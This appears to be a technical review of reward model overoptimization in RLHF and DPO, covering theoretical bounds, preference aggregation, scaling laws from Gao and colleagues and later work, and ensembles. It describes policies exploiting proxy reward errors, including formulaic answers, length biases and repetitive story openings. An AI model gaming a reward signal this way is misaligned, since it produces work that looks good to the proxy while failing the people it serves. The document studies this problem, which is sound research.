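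S is small when rewards can be large. It equals 1/(2 + e^(−2F) + e^(2F)), where F is the largest allowed length of the vector of feature weights, so 1/S is about 9.5 for F = 1 and 22,000 for F = 5. When one response is much better than another, labellers almost always choose the better one, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

Minimizing the bound means choosing the smallest possible λ, since λ appears only in the first term. But in the exploit example, a small λ is disastrous. The bound still holds there because its second term accounts for the worst-covered direction at every λ, and so is already large if the data barely cover exploits. The bound can therefore guarantee good results when the comparisons cover everything, but it isn't useful for choosing a penalty when they don't.

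Nika and colleagues also analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's estimation term is proportional to 1/(λn), so λ can't be too small. If no weighted sum of the features matches the gold reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data doesn't remove. DPO's corresponding term is proportional to λ, so developers can reduce it by lowering λ as the data grow.

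A different divergence can weaken the need to cover everything. The chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖π0) is the variance of the ratio π/π0 under the base policy. The rise in the average error is the covariance of e with that ratio, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. So for every policy,

gold gain ≥ proxy gain − s √(χ²(π‖π0)),

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. In the exploit example s is 0.063. At λ = 0.25 the bound guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.474, and the true value is 0.483. At λ = 0.1 it correctly allows for the collapse to −0.095. The chi-squared divergence works better here than KL because it grows with the factor by which the policy multiplies a rare response's probability, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

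This suggests choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side instead of the proxy gain alone. The chosen policy's gold gain is at least the gold gain of any other policy π′ minus 2s √(χ²(π′‖π0)). In the example, a policy that gives only good responses has a chi-squared divergence of 9.1, so the chosen policy is certain to gain at least 0.901 − 0.381 = 0.52. The base policy has to cover only π′ well, not every response that training might exploit. But developers need an estimate of s, and the best choice of π′ depends on the unknown gold reward.

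### Users who disagree

All of this assumes a single gold reward. When users want different things, a natural goal is the highest average utility, but even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which policy achieves it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user chooses between two responses with log odds equal to β times the difference in utility, so a larger β means more decisive users. The distortion of an alignment method is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility possible within the KL budget to the average utility the method achieves.

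If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose 2.5% of users give response a a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the remaining users give a 0 and everything else 0.01. The few enthusiasts choose a 99.3% of the time, the others choose against it slightly more than half the time, and every pair of responses ends up tied. Average utility is about 2.5 times as high for a as for any other response, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it.

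Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit for every KL budget and every way of choosing comparison pairs. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the budget beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues note that the proof also works for other convex limits on drift, such as the chi-squared divergence that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The guarantee applies to average utility and doesn't ensure a gain over the base policy. A distortion of 2.5 guarantees at least 40% of the best average utility, so a method that starts from a base policy at 50% can meet the guarantee without improving on the base policy.

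RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. With β = 10, suppose 99.98% of users give them utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, while the other 0.02% give them 0, 1 and 0. Almost everyone chooses c over a or b, but the small minority makes c lose to b slightly more often than to a. If c appears in comparisons 100,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model mostly fits the comparisons with c and ranks b above a. Suppose also that the base policy writes a and b about equally often and c almost never. With a budget of ln 2 nats, RLHF then moves nearly all its probability to b, whose average utility is 0.0002. The best policy within this budget would choose a, whose average utility is 0.1, so the distortion is about 500.

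The example needs an extreme mismatch, in which c dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the base policy's output. Even if the base policy wrote c with a probability of e^(−100), which is far too rare to observe, RLHF would use part of its budget on c and the ratio would fall to about 3. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on the mismatch, and they leave open what happens without it.

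*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies RLHF with clipped rewards. It attributes the exponential growth in distortion to the mismatch between the distribution that generates the comparisons and the base policy, not to RLHF itself. In a regime the paper describes as representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is the largest log ratio between the two distributions. If they are the same, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

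The two papers are compatible, and together they give a practical reason to collect comparisons between the base policy's own responses. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, reward models ranked the base policy's responses more accurately when more of the training comparisons came from that policy. This offers some support, but the labels came from a single reward model instead of many users.

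## Experiments that measure gold reward

In theory, gold reward can peak and then fall as a policy moves away from the base policy π0. The height and position of the peak depend on errors in the proxy that developers can't observe. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people as the gold standard, so they could observe these errors. They found that gold reward follows simple curves in √KL(π‖π0), whose peaks are an empirical ceiling on the gold gain.

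### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard. They made 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses from a policy and always labelling the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

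"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" based the form of its best-of-n curve for gold reward on results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and their KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

### Two curves and their peaks

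Let d = √KL(π‖π0). The gold gain R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for PPO.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Here β is not a penalty weight. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the optimal policy's gold gain would be linear in d, so a positive β reflects errors that become more harmful as the policy moves away from the base. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

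Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd. For PPO, it is α − β − β ln d, so α − β ln d equals β at the peak.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak, d | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Highest gold gain | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain returns to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest best-of-n score, but that is the position of the peak.

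Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in plots, so the coefficients used here are round numbers for illustration. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.8 standard deviations when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws per answer. The peak is broad, with a gain of at least 0.75 from 2.25 to 6.25 nats. For PPO with α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.01 when d = e^1.4 ≈ 4.06, or 16.4 nats.

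The PPO peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.2, raises the highest gain from 1.01 to 1.48 and moves the peak from 16.4 to 54.6 nats. For best-of-n, a 20% reduction raises the highest gain from 0.8 to 1.0 and moves the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats. A small error in a fitted β can therefore cause a large error in the predicted best stopping point for PPO.

The PPO curve must be wrong near the base policy, where its slope is infinite. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the square-root bound limits the gain to √2 d. In the example, the curve exceeds this limit only at KL below 0.0015 nats, so the flaw has no practical effect. Gao and colleagues tried a version with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it predicted gains at high KL less accurately.

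PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although PPO peaks at a somewhat higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise a proxy, since some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward.

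They also used the PPO curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during training. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k, the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k R(d/k) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The highest gain is then k times as large and occurs at k² times the KL. In the example, four rounds would raise the highest gain from 1.01 to 4.06, which would occur at 263 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short.

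### Larger reward models

A larger proxy reward model raises the peak gold reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For PPO, a single α fitted all proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

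Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit from size in a newer kind of reward model, which writes a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each one. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. They trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then used these judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly compares two new responses from the current policy. Among the judges that answered directly, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was the best for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

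Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Results from Raychev and colleagues complicate this finding. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight settings they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating. Those policies also lost more between their peak and the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did after longer training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

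With reasoning judges, larger policies reached their peak gold reward sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. This may conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely affects where the peak occurs, but they measured its position in KL divergence, not in training steps.

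### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and above that, more data raised gold scores. Repeating data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives a validation loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

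Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law for the data. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and contains no information about the others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those covered, about 2pM in number. Combining this limit with the square-root bound gives

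gold gain ≤ σ √(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They also construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this bound when both the KL budget and the number of comparisons are large. The bound suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM) nats, because a larger budget can't make up for missing data. Extra data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ.

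To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold gain on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, under best-of-n and under exponential reweighting of the same responses. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, four formulas with two free parameters each fitted the peaks as follows:

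| Peak gold gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth, but the square root is less certain. A statistical test couldn't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the test favoured √(ln M). Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, and the benefit could come from either.

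The theory explains how high the peak can be, but not the decline after it. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so its average always equals the average gold reward, and more optimisation never lowers that average. Neither property is guaranteed for a trained reward model. Real gold scores also weren't normally distributed. For each of four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

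### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL in their PPO runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured a gap between reinforcement learning and the frontier. A better algorithm could close this gap without improving gold reward, because some of the extra proxy reward may come from exploiting the proxy's errors, as the theory allows.

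If a penalty acts like early stopping, it should lower gold reward when it stops training before the peak. Raychev and colleagues saw this in online DPO. Weakening the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, though the rise wasn't steady. They recorded smoothed KL values, so the runs don't show whether the penalty also changed gold reward at equal KL.

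### Training without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate proxy reward for the policy to exploit, but quality still peaks and then declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained with seven penalty weights and used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

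Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The PPO formula, d(α − β ln d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula with a free constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak in d but don't show which formula is right. Neither formula can hold at every d, since both fall below 0 when d is large enough and a win rate can't.

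Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to responses that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is then lowest for any policy that makes the first two equally likely. That includes a policy that splits all the probability evenly between them, but also one that gives the third response a probability of 1, although nobody judged it.

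*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same curve to compare training methods, fitting it to TL;DR win rates judged by a gold reward model. Win rates for existing methods again declined at high KL, while a version of DPO with importance weights stayed at a much lower KL and avoided the decline under weak KL penalties.

### Ensembles of reward models

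Averaging several proxies helps only with errors they don't share, so experiments with ensembles also test how much of the error is shared. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

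In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, or a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, gold reward didn't decline when the ensemble used the minimum of its models' scores or a variance penalty. It did decline when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold reward, but they prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of λ = 0.01. A single proxy needed λ = 0.2 to prevent the decline and ended with a clearly lower gold score. So ensembles could raise the gold reward that PPO reached, while Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone did not.

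In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human labels instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five versions of each T5 model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But for summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

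Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. Some failures persisted in every ensemble because all its members shared the same errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

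The two papers may disagree partly because their labels came from different sources. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments were random, whereas human labellers can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### When the gold standard is wrong

A gold model can be wrong about quality. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the correct answer's score.

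If the proxy and the gold model share such errors, the measured peak can be too high and come too late. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of such sharing. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, other reward models from the same pretraining run rated the winners higher than reward models from different runs did. Raychev and colleagues used policies, judges and a gold model that were all from the Qwen3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama to label data for Qwen3 proxies, which should reduce this problem.

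Raychev and colleagues also asked a second, larger Qwen3 model to compare some of their best policies. In one setting, the direct-answer judge's policy led by 135 Elo points in the gold ratings, which normally corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons, but it won only 17 of 40 with the second model. In another, it led by 269 points, which corresponds to winning 82%, and won 25 of 40. The samples are small, but they suggest that part of the advantage was specific to the gold model. In the first setting, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line, which might seem repetitive to people who read more than one.

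### Predicting the peak before training

Estimating the coefficients α and β requires gold scores from policies that someone has already optimised, so the curves are less useful for planning than a limit calculated from the base policy. Extrapolation helps somewhat. Gao and colleagues predicted best-of-n results at 10 nats from data up to 6 nats, and because the coefficients change smoothly with proxy size, developers can estimate them for a size they haven't tried.

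For best-of-n, developers can measure gold reward without training a policy. They can score one large set of base-policy responses with both the proxy and the gold standard, then calculate the gold gain for every smaller n. They can also apply the covariance formula to the gold rewards to calculate the optimal policy's gain. Aouad and colleagues in effect used this method for their exponentially reweighted policies. With 8,192 responses per prompt, the method can't measure gains beyond a KL divergence of ln 8,192 = 9.0 nats. PPO may also follow a different path from the optimal policy. If people are the gold standard, they would also have to rate the responses that score highest on the proxy.
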